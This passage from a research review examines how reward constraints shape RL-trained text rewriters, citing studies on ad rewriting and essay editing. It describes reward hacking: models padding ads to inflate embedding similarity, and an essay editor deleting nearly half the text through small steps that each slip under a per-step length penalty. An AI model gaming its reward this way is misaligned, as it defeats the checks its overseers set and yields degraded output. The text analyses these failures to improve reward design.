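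Ho and colleagues did not test a reward without the faithfulness part or report the length of the rewritten ads. Padding could have raised the reward, because an ad that repeats the words of a query may become more similar to the query while staying similar to the original ad. They used a MiniLM embedding model, and *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* found that a MiniLM model generally gave texts higher similarity scores after repetition lengthened them.

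### When a similarity term also controls length

The clearest measurement of one constraint's effect on the other comes from a system that tended to write too little. Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026), in *RLDE*, trained a model to improve essays through small edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces a few words. The reward measures readability, grammar and how predictable the wording is. Deleting text is an easy way to raise a readability score, so the researchers added two penalties:

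- similarity penalty = 2.0 × the amount by which similarity falls below 0.85
- length penalty = 1.5 × the amount by which the length ratio falls below 0.80

They then removed the similarity penalty and trained the model again.

| Reward | Final length compared with original | Meaning kept | Gain in readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both penalties | 97% | 0.93 | +10.1 |
| No similarity penalty | 55% | 0.62 | +14.2 |

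Without the similarity penalty, the model deleted almost half the text and got a better readability score for it. The length penalty was apparently still active but didn't stop the deletions, probably because both penalties compare each version with the one just before it, not with the original. The average paragraph has about 65 tokens, and one edit can delete at most five. Each of five such deletions therefore leaves at least 89% of the previous version and doesn't trigger the length penalty. Together they leave only 62% of the paragraph, and the system can select the same paragraph again.

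Smirnov's rewriter doesn't have this gap because it produces a whole snippet at once. A system that revises a page repeatedly would have it, and could lengthen the page as gradually as Parkar and colleagues' model shortened its essays. Measuring both length and similarity against the first version would prevent that.

The result also shows that a similarity term can partly replace a length penalty. It discourages deletion more reliably than padding, because deleting half a text removes meaning, while on-topic padding leaves the original meaning in place.

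No known study runs a full ablation, training the same rewriter with neither constraint, with each one alone and with both. Parkar and colleagues ran two of these four versions, and their length penalty applies only to text that is too short. Smirnov trained with neither constraint and with length alone. Smirnov also ran a similarity trial, but gives no figures for it and doesn't say whether the length term was active. A useful ablation would report the length of the rewrites, how often the selector cites them, and what share of their claims the original page supports. A different model or people should measure that share, since a rewriter can learn to exploit the similarity score it trains on.
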